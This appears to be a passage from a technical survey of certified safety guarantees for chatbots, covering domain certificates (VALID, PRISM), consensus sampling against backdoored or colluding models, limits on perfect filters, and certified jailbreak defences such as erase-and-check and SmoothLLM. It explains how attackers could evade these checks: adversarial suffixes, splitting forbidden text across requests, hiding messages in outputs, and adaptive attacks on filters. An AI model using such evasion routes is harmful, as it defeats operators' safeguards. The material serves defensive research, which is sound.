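- PRISM-GA (gradient ascent) raises the guide's probabilities for medical answers and lowers them for off-topic ones.
- PRISM-BC (binary classification) turns the guide into a classifier that gives each response a single score for how medical it is.

The other two, PRISM-NPO and PRISM-DPO, also keep the guide close to a reference model during training. Zhang and colleagues suspect this prevents the guide from learning a sharp boundary.

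PRISM uses VALID's certificate with the new guide in place of the old one. The certificate holds even if the guide is a classifier, because the proof requires only that $G(y)$ be positive and depend only on the response, not that it be a probability. A guide that scored every response close to zero would therefore give very low limits, but it would also reject every answer, so the limits are informative only alongside the false rejection rate.

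For the same reason, some of the measured gains matter less than they appear to. PRISM-GA lowered the median limit on off-topic answers by thousands of orders of magnitude more than VALID did. But once the limit on a response is below any probability the main model would realistically give it, the response never passes, and lowering the limit further changes nothing.

#### Measured gains over VALID

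The rates of correct and mistaken rejections are more useful for comparing the methods. VALID correctly rejected 90.5% of off-topic answers from Llama 3 (8B) and wrongly rejected 9.4% of medical ones. Both PRISM methods did better on both measures. PRISM-GA correctly rejected 97.6% and wrongly rejected 3.1%, while PRISM-BC correctly rejected 98.5% but wrongly rejected 8.6%.

PRISM-BC had wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the medical answers from the dataset. The increase to 8.6% suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of PubMedQA answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general drop in performance to differences between the dataset's answers and the model's.

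They also used two collections of real chatbot conversations that were not used in training. On one, LMSYS-Chat-1M, VALID had to reject more than half of the medical answers to get any domain certificate below 1. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC could do so while rejecting fewer than 20%.

The largest differences are in the PubMedQA scores at a given domain certificate.

| Method and source of the result | No certificate | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
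|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, reported by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, repeated by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

PRISM-BC loses almost nothing on the benchmark, even at $10^{-10}$. But the benchmark checks whether the guide accepts the dataset's written answers, and PRISM-BC makes almost no mistakes on those. The loss would probably be larger with answers written by the main model.

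The two results for VALID differ greatly, even though Zhang and colleagues used the guide that Emde and colleagues had published. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that they used a broader set of off-topic answers. Because the worst answer in the set determines the threshold, a few answers with relatively high probability under the guide are enough to force a much stricter threshold. If so, a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ means little unless the operator also states which off-topic answers were in the test set.

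#### Disguised questions and false medical answers

Zhang and colleagues noticed that VALID often misclassified mathematics as medicine. They had a language model write 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories, for example as dosage calculations. VALID rejected 86% of them, but only at a threshold that also rejected 17% of medical answers. Getting any domain certificate below 1 on this set required rejecting about 30% of medical answers. PRISM-BC rejected all the disguised problems without rejecting any medical answers.

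Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the guides could recognise false medical claims. They reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a language model write convincing explanations for the reversed answers. Given one true and one false answer, VALID's guide would rank the false one as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 84% for the pretrained model with no further training and 92% for PRISM-BC. Pretraining evidently helps a guide judge meaning, but even the best guide would often be wrong. PRISM's guides do not receive the prompt either, so Zhang and colleagues list the "Once a year" case as a limitation of their own method.

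None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the guide. The disguised problems come closest, but a language model wrote them without probing what the guide would accept. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they re-tested once they adapted their attacks, so a perfect score on 100 fixed problems is weak evidence about a determined attacker. Such an attacker would look for harmful text that PRISM-BC scores as medical. If they found some, the theorem would still hold, but the limit for that text could be 1.

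## From single forbidden responses to the whole forbidden set

Someone who wants help with tax fraud would accept any of many possible plans from the chatbot. A domain certificate limits the probability of each plan separately, so the operator still needs to know how likely the chatbot is to give at least one of them.

### Adding up the limits

For any prompt, the probability of getting some response in the forbidden set $F$ is the sum of the probabilities of the individual responses in it, so it cannot exceed the sum of their atomic limits. Emde and colleagues point this out but do not use the sum. They explain that the number of forbidden responses grows exponentially with length and that the set is hard to describe precisely enough to add up the limits. They use the highest single limit instead because they think a finite sample gives a better estimate of it than of the sum.

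Their theorem still shows what the sum would look like. VALID passes a response of $N$ tokens only if the main model's probability for it is at most $2^{kN}$ times the guide's. Let $F_N$ be the forbidden responses with $N$ tokens, and let $G(F_N)$ be the total probability that the guide gives to all of them. Adding VALID's limits over $F_N$ gives

$$\Pr[\text{response in } F_N \mid x] \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N)$$

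This is a derivation from the theorem and does not appear in the paper. The right side is below 1, and so says something, only if

$$G(F_N) < \frac{2^{-kN}}{T}$$

With $k = 5$, $N = 50$ and $T = 1$, the guide's total probability for all forbidden responses of 50 tokens would have to be below $2^{-250}$, or about $10^{-75}$. A guide that produced a forbidden response of this length once in a million samples would miss this target by a factor of about $10^{69}$. Random sampling could not confirm that a guide met the target, since that would take more than $10^{75}$ samples with no forbidden response among them.

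In the worked example for VALID, the guide gave every token of an off-topic response a probability of $2^{-7}$, so a response of 50 tokens had a limit of $2^{-100}$. Such limits sum to 1 once there are $2^{100}$ forbidden responses. Four acceptable choices at each of the 50 positions are enough to produce that many.

A system can actually reach this sum. Suppose a prompt makes the main model write only tax-fraud plans, choosing evenly among those $2^{100}$ wordings. Each wording then has a probability of exactly $2^{-100}$, which is within its limit, so VALID passes all of them. The user gets a plan every time, yet the certificate is still correct for each wording. Something similar probably explains why at least a tenth of Llama's off-topic answers in the medical experiment would have passed without any attack.

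Emde and colleagues analyse an attacker who wants one particular response and must keep its probability just under the threshold. An attacker who would accept any plan can instead look for prompts that make the model vary its wording. This may be hard, because the guide also gives unusual wordings a lower probability, which lowers their limits.

The sum is so large because VALID's allowance grows with the length of the response. With a fixed allowance of $c$ bits for the whole response, the same sum over forbidden responses of all lengths would be $2^c \cdot T \cdot G(F)$. Emde and colleagues make the allowance grow because a fixed one would block long in-domain answers.

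### One bad response a year

Emde and colleagues give an example of how an operator might choose the level of a certificate. For a system that handles 10 requests per second, and whose operator can tolerate one out-of-domain response from a test set per year, they recommend a domain certificate of about $10^{-9}$.

The system handles about 315 million requests a year. At a limit of $10^{-9}$ per request, the expected number of times it gives one particular forbidden response is at most 0.32 a year, well within the target. But the operator in the example is worried about a whole set of responses. If the set contains 10,000 responses, each with a limit of $10^{-9}$, the guaranteed maximum for the expected total is 10,000 times higher, at about 3,150 a year or nearly nine a day.

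The real number would almost certainly be much lower, because most users are not attackers and few prompts would bring many forbidden responses to their limits at once. But the certificate alone does not guarantee this. To guarantee at most one response a year from the whole list, the operator would need a domain certificate of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, which would require VALID to reject more legitimate answers.

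For a finite list, an easier solution is to add up the individual limits instead of multiplying the highest one by 10,000. If one response has a limit of $10^{-9}$ and the others have limits of $10^{-20}$, the total is still about $10^{-9}$. The operator has already calculated all the limits to find the highest, so the sum takes almost no extra computation and would be more useful to report.

### From a test list to the real forbidden set

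Some operators can list every response they want to forbid. A company might want to stop its chatbot from reproducing a particular confidential document, for example, and VALID's limits are lowest for long, exact texts that look nothing like the guide's training data. Far more often, the list is only a sample from a set of forbidden responses that nobody can write out in full.

If the operator drew the $n$ responses on the list independently from some distribution of forbidden text, the next draw from that distribution has at most a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding the certified level, because each of the $n + 1$ responses is equally likely to be the worst. With 10,000 responses, this bound is about one in 10,000.

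However, this is an average over forbidden responses, and an attacker will look for the exceptions rather than pick a response at random. Adding responses to the list can raise its highest limit but never lower it, so a shorter list can make a system look safer.

The sample may also come from the wrong distribution. In the medical experiment, the forbidden responses were short general-knowledge answers from SQuAD. People who misuse a medical chatbot are more likely to want computer code, essays or advice on a crime. A guide trained on medical research probably gives such text a very low probability too, but the experiment does not show this.

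The test list also contains no padded responses, such as 100 tokens of health advice followed by the tax-fraud plan. Any sensible operator would count that response as forbidden, so in the worked example the domain certificate for the real forbidden set is 1, however low the figure for the test list is.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, limit the probability of the whole unsafe set without requiring anyone to define it. Their concern is outputs that no inspection can recognise as unsafe, such as an image with a hidden message or a long program with a deliberate security hole. Their method uses several models, and the operator assumes that some are safe without knowing which.

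A response is less suspicious if several models could have produced it. If a compromised model hides a message in an image, it gives that exact image a much higher probability than an uncompromised model would, even though the image looks normal.

Suppose there are $m$ models, and the operator wants a guarantee relative to the safest $s$ of them. For each prompt, the algorithm repeats these steps for up to $R$ rounds:

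1. It picks one of the $m$ models at random, and this model generates a response $y$.
2. It calculates the probability of $y$ under every model and sorts the results from lowest to highest.
3. It returns $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest results divided by the average of all $m$.

If no round returns a response, the algorithm abstains.

For example, if $s = 2$ and three models give an ordinary response probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the algorithm accepts it with probability $0.025 / 0.03$, or about 83%. If a compromised model gives its own response a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of only about 6 in a million.

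#### The guarantee

Let $U$ be any set of unsafe responses, and let $p_{(1)}(U \mid x), \dots, p_{(m)}(U \mid x)$ be the models' probabilities of producing something in $U$ for prompt $x$, from lowest to highest. The probability $q(U \mid x)$ that the algorithm returns something in $U$ satisfies

$$q(U \mid x) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U \mid x)$$

For every prompt and every set $U$, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

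The proof starts with a single round. The chance that the algorithm both generates and accepts $y$ in that round is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities for $y$, because the average over all models cancels out. This is no higher than the average over any $s$ models, including the $s$ safest. Summed over all responses in $U$, the chance of acceptance in one round is therefore at most the average risk of the $s$ safest models. There are at most $R$ rounds, so the total chance is at most $R$ times that average.

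The limits for single responses can be added here because the factor $R$ does not depend on response length. If the three models have risks of $10^{-6}$, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and 1 for some prompt, then with $s = 2$ and $R = 10$ the limit for the whole unsafe set is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The third model's unsafe behaviour does not affect this limit, whereas an operator who picked one of the three models at random would get an unsafe response a third of the time.

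The operator can run the algorithm without defining $U$. But to put a number on the right side, he needs to know how risky the safest models are, which requires a definition of unsafe responses and some way to measure or limit them. The theorem gives the combined system a guarantee only if the models already have one.

#### Abstention

With a fixed factor, the algorithm may often refuse to answer. How often it refuses depends on the overlap between the models. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible responses, of the lower of the probabilities the two models assign to each response. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same response.

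Kalai and colleagues consider three models, two of which are safe and have an overlap of at least 0.2. The probability of abstaining after $R$ rounds is then at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% for 10 rounds and just under 1% for 44. But going from 10 to 44 rounds also raises the limit on the risk in the example above from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$. They prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention probability and the risk limit at once.

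An overlap of 0.2 is realistic for a yes-or-no question but probably far too high for long text, where small differences in style and word choice add up. Vyas and colleagues found little overlap in their copyright experiments, even between models trained in the same way. With an overlap of one in a million, the algorithm might need more than a million rounds to answer half the time, and the limit would be more than a million times the risk of the safest models.

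The same problem would arise if an operator used VALID's guide as one of two models, with $s = 1$. The theorem would limit the probability of the whole forbidden set to $R \cdot G(F)$ for every prompt, as the operator wants, but the system would almost never reply, because the guide does not see the question and so gives any particular answer a tiny probability. VALID avoids this with an allowance that grows with length, and therefore loses the limit on the whole set.

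Kalai and colleagues suggest building models that overlap more, for example by having a small, trusted model write the answers while larger models give it short hints or check the result. They also note that models may already overlap enough when outputs are short and tightly specified, such as chemical formulas. The same might be true for a chatbot that only confirms orders or opening times, although they did not test one.

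One test of consensus sampling used three image sources. Two produced ordinary samples from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available image generator, and the third used the same model but hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, and it should be read as one. With 30 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The two honest sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the experiment does not measure how often the algorithm would abstain with models from different developers.

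#### When the models share a flaw

If some prompt makes every model give an unsafe response half the time, the limit is $R/2$, which rules nothing out once $R$ is 2 or more. This is a serious problem for a public chatbot because some strings of junk characters jailbreak many models, including models from different developers. An attacker who uses one makes the supposedly safe models more likely to give unsafe responses too.

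Kalai and colleagues therefore think the method may be better at stopping backdoors than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model so that it misbehaves on a particular prompt. To defeat consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than $m - s$ of the models, which is difficult if different companies trained them. An attacker with a jailbreak that already works on all the models doesn't have to plant anything.

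Consensus sampling's guarantee holds for every prompt, as VALID's does, but the attacker can influence both sides of the inequality. VALID keeps its limit fixed by hiding the prompt from the guide. Consensus sampling shows the prompt to all the models, so an operator who wants a single limit for every prompt must first bound the safest models' risk across all prompts.

#### A version that never abstains

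*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. It runs the same $R$ rounds but records the responses it rejects. If every round fails, it keeps the rejected responses that had the highest chances of acceptance, up to $s$ of them. For each one, it adds up the $m - s$ highest probabilities that the models assigned to that response, and it returns the response with the largest total.

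The limit on the risk then has a second term:

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \mu(U) + (1 - Z)^R \cdot \rho(U)$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models, $(1 - Z)^R$ is the probability that all $R$ rounds fail, and $\rho(U)$ is the probability that the final choice is then unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because $(1 - Z)^R$ shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows.

This is true if $Z$, which measures the overlap, stays fixed and $R$ is large enough. The paper's experiments suggest that the term can be large in practice. The original algorithm abstains exactly when all $R$ rounds fail, and it did so in about 72% of trials when fewer than half of the models were unsafe. In the same settings, the new algorithm would have had to fall back on a rejected response equally often.

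An attacker who controls $m - s$ models can also exploit the final choice by having all of them give the same unsafe response a probability close to 1, which makes its total very large. If $R$ is no greater than $s$, the algorithm keeps every rejected response, including this one, for the final comparison.

The experiments simulated safe models from the output probabilities of three Qwen models and unsafe ones from altered versions of these. The paper counts a response as safe if a safe model generated it, whatever it contains. The last column below is 100% minus the reported figure.

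| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% |
| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable version | 82.88% | 0% | 17.12% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.90% | 0% | 32.10% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports the increase in answers from safe models as a large gain in safety, but answers from unsafe models also became about twice as common in both settings. The new version is clearly more useful, and when unsafe models collude, a much larger share of its answers comes from safe models. The original is still safer for an operator who would rather have the chatbot decline than take a risk.

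### Policies that no filter can enforce exactly

An operator might hope for something simpler, a filter that blocks every forbidden response and passes every permitted one. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) examine when such a filter can exist. The paper is an early version of a technical report, but its results follow from classical theorems by Turing, Gödel and Rice.

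If the model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. This means that some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly determine whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can serve as the filter, and an exact filter would provide such an algorithm.

A filter can check any output for certain banned phrases, but a ban on programs that ever delete a user's files is undecidable. For example, a program might run some other program and delete the files once the other one finishes. Classifying it correctly requires determining whether the other program ever finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. A ban on all false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable.

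For an undecidable policy, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. The same limits apply when the filter is another language model, because a language model is also an algorithm.

This rules out less than it may seem to. Amer and colleagues list several things that remain possible:

- If responses have a maximum length, as they do in any deployed chatbot, there are only finitely many of them and an exact filter exists. But no general method can construct it from the policy and the length, and it could be impractical to build.
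- A filter can block everything forbidden if the operator accepts that it also blocks some permitted responses.
- A filter's average error can be very small, because infinitely many mistakes may all be on texts that hardly ever occur.
- A monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop each one can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions.

The theorem doesn't apply to VALID or consensus sampling, since neither claims to be exact. Both sometimes reject good responses and have some probability of allowing bad ones. The last item on the list is useful for chatbots that can take actions. If a customer-service bot can issue refunds, the operator can block every refund above a fixed amount, which is much easier than recognising every conversation that might lead to one.

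Amer and colleagues also warn that a low average error does not protect against someone who searches for the filter's mistakes. Suppose 1% of uses come from attackers who succeed half the time, and each success costs the operator at least £1,000. The expected loss is then at least £5 per use, however accurate the filter is on ordinary text. They recommend replacing any rule of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

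They add that blocking a response can also do harm, for instance when a filter withholds a warning that someone needed. They acknowledge that their theorem does not show how often this happens. Still, the operator of a health chatbot has good reason to look at which legitimate answers a safeguard rejects, and not only how many.

### Repeated requests and harm spread over several answers

These limits each apply to one response at a time. If a limit $\varepsilon$ on the whole forbidden set holds for every prompt, the chance of at least one forbidden response in $n$ requests is at most $n\varepsilon$. This is true even if the attacker reads each answer before writing the next prompt, because the limit covers that prompt too. An operator could cap the number of requests per user to keep $n\varepsilon$ small, although a user with many accounts could get around the cap.

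Splitting a text into parts is more damaging. In the worked example, a 50-token off-topic text has a limit of $2^{-100}$, so an attacker could not expect to get it in any realistic number of attempts. If he asks for it in ten pieces of five tokens, each piece has a limit of $2^{-10}$. At best he would need about 1,000 attempts per piece, or roughly 10,000 in total, which would take about 17 minutes at 10 requests per second. He also has to recognise the right piece, which is easy if he is copying a known text and harder if he is looking for information he does not have.

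Critics have raised the same objection to near access-freeness, the copyright guarantee on which VALID is based. Its factor of $2^k$ is the same for outputs of any length, so the limit covers a whole set of outputs. But it applies separately to each prompt, so after $n$ responses the combined factor is $2^{kn}$. If a user requests one token at a time, the combined factor grows with each token, as VALID's does within a single long response.

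*Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, which raises this objection, accepts that the method may still give useful protection in many ordinary situations. Vyas and colleagues had argued that a few bits of leaked information are unlikely to violate copyright, because copyright protects only works with a certain minimum of content. An operator who worries about misuse cannot rely on this argument, because harmful information can be as short as a single number, such as a dangerous dose.

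Kalai and colleagues calculate that a compromised model can communicate at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response through consensus sampling, where $R$ is the number of rounds. With 10 rounds, that is about 3.5 bits. Each hidden number in their image experiment took up 67 bits, so a compromised model would need at least 20 responses to pass one on reliably. They acknowledge that such leaks can accumulate over repeated calls.

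The hardest case is harm from answers that are each permitted. Someone could ask a series of innocent questions and combine the answers into something the operator would never have provided in one piece. Even a guarantee that the model never gives a forbidden response would not prevent this, because no single answer is in the forbidden set. Kalai and colleagues say that their notion of an unsafe set does not include harm from multiple interactions, and Amer and colleagues also leave combinations of permitted outputs out of their analysis.

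In principle, an operator could define the forbidden set in terms of whole conversations. The statistical certificates for conversations partly do this, but the test by Wang and colleagues counts a conversation as a failure only if at least one of its answers is harmful. To catch harm that builds up gradually, the judge would have to consider all the answers together. Even then, an attacker could spread questions over several accounts or several companies' chatbots, and no single operator would see the whole conversation.

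## Certificates for altered versions of a known prompt

An operator may have checked that a health chatbot declines a plain request for help with tax fraud. The operator would also like a guarantee that the chatbot declines every slightly altered version of that request, such as the same sentence with junk characters at the end.

The certified radius is the largest change to a prompt, in tokens or characters, for which such a guarantee still holds. Let $h(x) = 1$ mean that the system catches or refuses prompt $x$. A harmful prompt $x$ has a certified radius of $r$ if

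$$h(x') = 1 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that differs from } x \text{ by at most } r \text{ changes}$$

Nobody can establish this by trying all the altered prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{28}$ ways to add six tokens to the end of a request, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

### Randomised smoothing

The idea comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a model mistake one object for another. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published randomised smoothing, which became the standard guarantee against such changes. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Two similar pictures produce almost the same mix of noisy copies, so the votes cannot differ much. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, restate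 the result as a formula. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the right label, then after a change of size $d$ the share is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The vote stays correct as long as this share is above one half, so the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Tokens cannot change by a tiny amount, so researchers add noise to text by deleting, hiding or replacing tokens at random.

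### Erase-and-check

An early certificate for jailbreaks needs no randomness at all. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a procedure called erase-and-check, which puts a safety filter in front of the chatbot. In its simplest form, it assumes that the attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request:

1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
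2. The procedure deletes the last token and the filter checks what remains, then the last two tokens, and so on up to $d$.
3. If the filter flags any of these texts, the system rejects the prompt.

Suppose someone adds six junk tokens to a request for help with tax fraud, and $d$ is 10. The filter checks 11 texts, the full prompt and ten shorter ones. The text left after six deletions is the original request. If the filter catches that request on its own, it also catches the altered prompt, whatever the six tokens are.

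This is the whole proof. For a filter that gives random answers, the chance of rejecting the attacked prompt is at least the chance of flagging the plain one. Averaged over a set of harmful prompts $P$, with any added string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\text{detection rate on } P + \alpha \;\ge\; \text{the filter's detection rate on } P$$

An operator can therefore calculate the guarantee without running a single attack. Kumar and colleagues used harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on 520 requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests. (By the Clopper-Pearson formula, a clean result on 120 random requests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5%.)

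Without erase-and-check, 12 tokens added by a version of GCG were enough to reduce the DistilBERT filter's detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check, the guarantee prevents the detection rate from falling below the filter's rate on the plain requests.

#### The number of checks and the false alarms

Increasing $d$ increases the number of texts to check but does not lower the certified detection rate. The number of texts also depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a prompt of 20 tokens and a limit of ten added tokens.

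| Where the attacker may add tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 11 |
| In one block anywhere | 156 |
| Separately, anywhere | 616,666 |

In the last case, the procedure has to try every way of deleting up to ten of the 20 tokens. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, it took 28 seconds per prompt even with the fast DistilBERT filter and a limit of six scattered tokens. They also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened texts. This still caught over 90% of the GCG attacks on the filter, but it provided no guarantee, because the procedure might skip the original harmful prompt.

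Every check can also reject a legitimate prompt. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each text, 21 checks would reject 19% of legitimate prompts and 156 checks would reject 79%. The measured rejection rates were much lower because the texts overlap and the filter tends to classify them alike. With up to 20 deletions from the end, the Llama 2 version rejected about 3% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%.

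These safe prompts were easy, however. ChatGPT wrote them, they averaged about 14 tokens, and they asked about subjects such as the life of Marie Curie. A health chatbot gets harder prompts, such as "How do I get rid of my husband's cough?" Deleting the last few tokens leaves "How do I get rid of my husband", which sounds harmful. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, and an operator could do the same with real messages.

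The proof does not depend on what the filter detects, so an operator could also use one that flags off-topic requests. The certified detection rate would again be the rate at which the filter flags plain off-topic requests. But many fragments of a legitimate question have no clear topic, so the filter would need to let those through.

Erase-and-check can reject a prompt when only one of the texts it checks is flagged, because it guards only against harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. People have little reason to disguise a harmless request as a harmful one. A majority vote over the same texts, as in ordinary randomised smoothing, would guard against both, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it could not certify added strings longer than half of $d$.

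### SmoothLLM and its revised certificate

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a vote. The system makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is jailbroken. The user receives one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

The method relies on the fact that attack strings found by automated search often stop working after a few typing errors. Its original guarantee depends on $k$-instability, the assumption that an attack string always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Under this assumption, if most copies have at least $k$ changes in the attack string, most of the answers are safe.

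Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two openly available models with 7 billion parameters each. They used strings from GCG and prompts from PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language. The attack success rate fell as they changed more characters, but it did not drop to zero at any particular $k$. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, they fitted the curve

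$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\, e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

They therefore weaken the assumption, requiring only that a copy with at least $k$ changes to the attack string produce a jailbreak with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The operator chooses an acceptable $\varepsilon$ and reads $k$ off the curve, which gives $k = 6$ for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The curve levels off at 1.3%, so no value of $k$ would support an $\varepsilon$ of 1%.

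If $X$ is the number of changes that happen to fall within the attack string, the probability $a$ that one copy gives a safe answer satisfies

$$a \ge (1 - \varepsilon) \cdot \Pr[X \ge k]$$

With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds if at least half of the answers are safe, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

Their example is a 240-character prompt containing a 100-character attack string. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy, so on average about ten of the changes fall within the string, and at least six fall there about 98% of the time. This makes $a$ at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach a success probability of 95%. By the formula, three would be enough, and with ten the defence would fail in only about 2 of every 100,000 attacks.

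That figure is too optimistic because the calculation uses $\varepsilon$ for two different quantities. The theorem requires a limit on each attack string's success rate, but the curve gives an average over many prompts. Suppose 5% of attack strings still work after any number of changes and the rest fail after six. The average success rate after six changes is then 5%, as the operator required. But for a string in that 5%, all ten copies produce a jailbreak, so the defence fails in about 5% of attacks, not two in 100,000.

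The other limits of the test that produced the curve also apply to the certificate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt the string to the random copies, and they warn that the curve may not hold for other attacks or models. PAIR's prompts were more robust than GCG's strings and would need a higher $k$ for the same $\varepsilon$. If someone invents an attack that tolerates typing errors, the theorem will still be true, but its assumption will not hold for that attack. Erase-and-check does not have this weakness, because its proof assumes nothing about the added tokens except that there are at most $d$ of them.

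### Attacks as a ceiling, proofs as a floor

Robustness here is the share of harmful prompts that the system would still refuse after the worst permitted change. The share it still refuses under a particular attack is an upper bound on robustness, because another attack might succeed where that one failed. The share for which someone has proved that no permitted change works is a lower bound. Stronger attacks and better proofs narrow the gap between the two bounds.

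#### The ceiling

To get a low upper bound on the defence's robustness, Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG, called I²-GCG, and let it add 20 tokens to each of 50 AdvBench requests. The attacker knows the defence and searches for a string that defeats the whole system, including the filter. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-3-8B still refused. For the middle column, the attacker optimised the string against the model alone, without knowing about the defence.

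| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker targets the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Reminder to answer responsibly | 98% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | not tested | 64% |

The first two defences look nearly perfect in one column and useless in the other. Nasr and colleagues found much the same when they adapted their attacks to published defences. Small details of the attack also matter a great deal. With 100 search steps against the filter for improbable text, I²-GCG succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 8% when it attacked only the model behind the filter. Its success rate was 9% when the search ignored that a string can split into different tokens once it is attached to a prompt, so a tester who overlooked this would have overestimated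 the filter's robustness.

The much higher figures for the random defences may only mean that the attack is bad at finding strings when every attempt gives a noisy answer. Chen and colleagues think so and call these ceilings loose. They point out that 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a filter, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous.

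The judge in this test checked each response for ten typical refusal phrases and counted any response without one, including nonsense, as a successful attack. Even the attack success rates of zero therefore depend on this way of judging.

#### The floor

For the random defences, Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a floor. They consider a detector that labels prompts as harmful or safe, and run it on many noisy copies of each prompt. The smoothed detector catches a prompt if the share of copies labelled harmful reaches a threshold $\tau$. For a known harmful prompt with share $q$, the floor is the lowest value the share could fall to if an attacker replaced $r$ tokens.

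The calculation uses only the total probability $q$ of the noisy copies of the known prompt that the detector flags. It assumes the worst case, in which the flagged copies are the set with that total probability that is least likely to arise from the altered prompt. Finding this set is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag to a given weight with items of the lowest total value. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the known prompt and whose value is its probability under the altered one. The solution is to take the copies in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first, until the weights add up to $q$.

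With random masking, there are only two kinds of item. Let $b$ be the probability of masking each token. If at least one of the $r$ replaced positions is visible, the copy shows a token that the altered prompt does not have, so it could not have come from that prompt and its value is zero. Such copies have a total weight of $1 - b^r$. If all $r$ positions are masked, the copy is equally likely under both prompts. The flagged share for the altered prompt is therefore at least

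$$q - (1 - b^r)$$

For example, if $b = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9999$, the flagged share is at least $0.9999 - 0.99 = 0.0099$ after two replacements and at least 0.0009 after three. After four, the lower bound is zero.

The guaranteed share is tiny even when the detector is almost perfect, so the threshold must be tiny too. Chen and colleagues use $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, so the system rejects a prompt if about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks harmful. At this threshold, the example has a certified radius of three tokens. The average radii on the 50 AdvBench requests were as follows.

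| Detector and permitted changes | Noise | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, anywhere in the prompt | Replaced tokens | 2.02 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B, anywhere in the prompt | Replaced tokens | 1.54 tokens |
| GPT-4o, anywhere in the prompt | SmoothLLM | 3.84 characters |
| Llama-3-8B, after the first ten tokens | Replaced tokens | 6.41 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B, after the first ten tokens | Masked tokens | 6.57 tokens |

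The last two rows come from the paper's suffix-attack setting. The defender adds padding to the end and applies noise to everything except the first ten tokens. The radius counts replacements within the noised region, so a radius of six does not mean that an attacker can add any six tokens to the end without effect.

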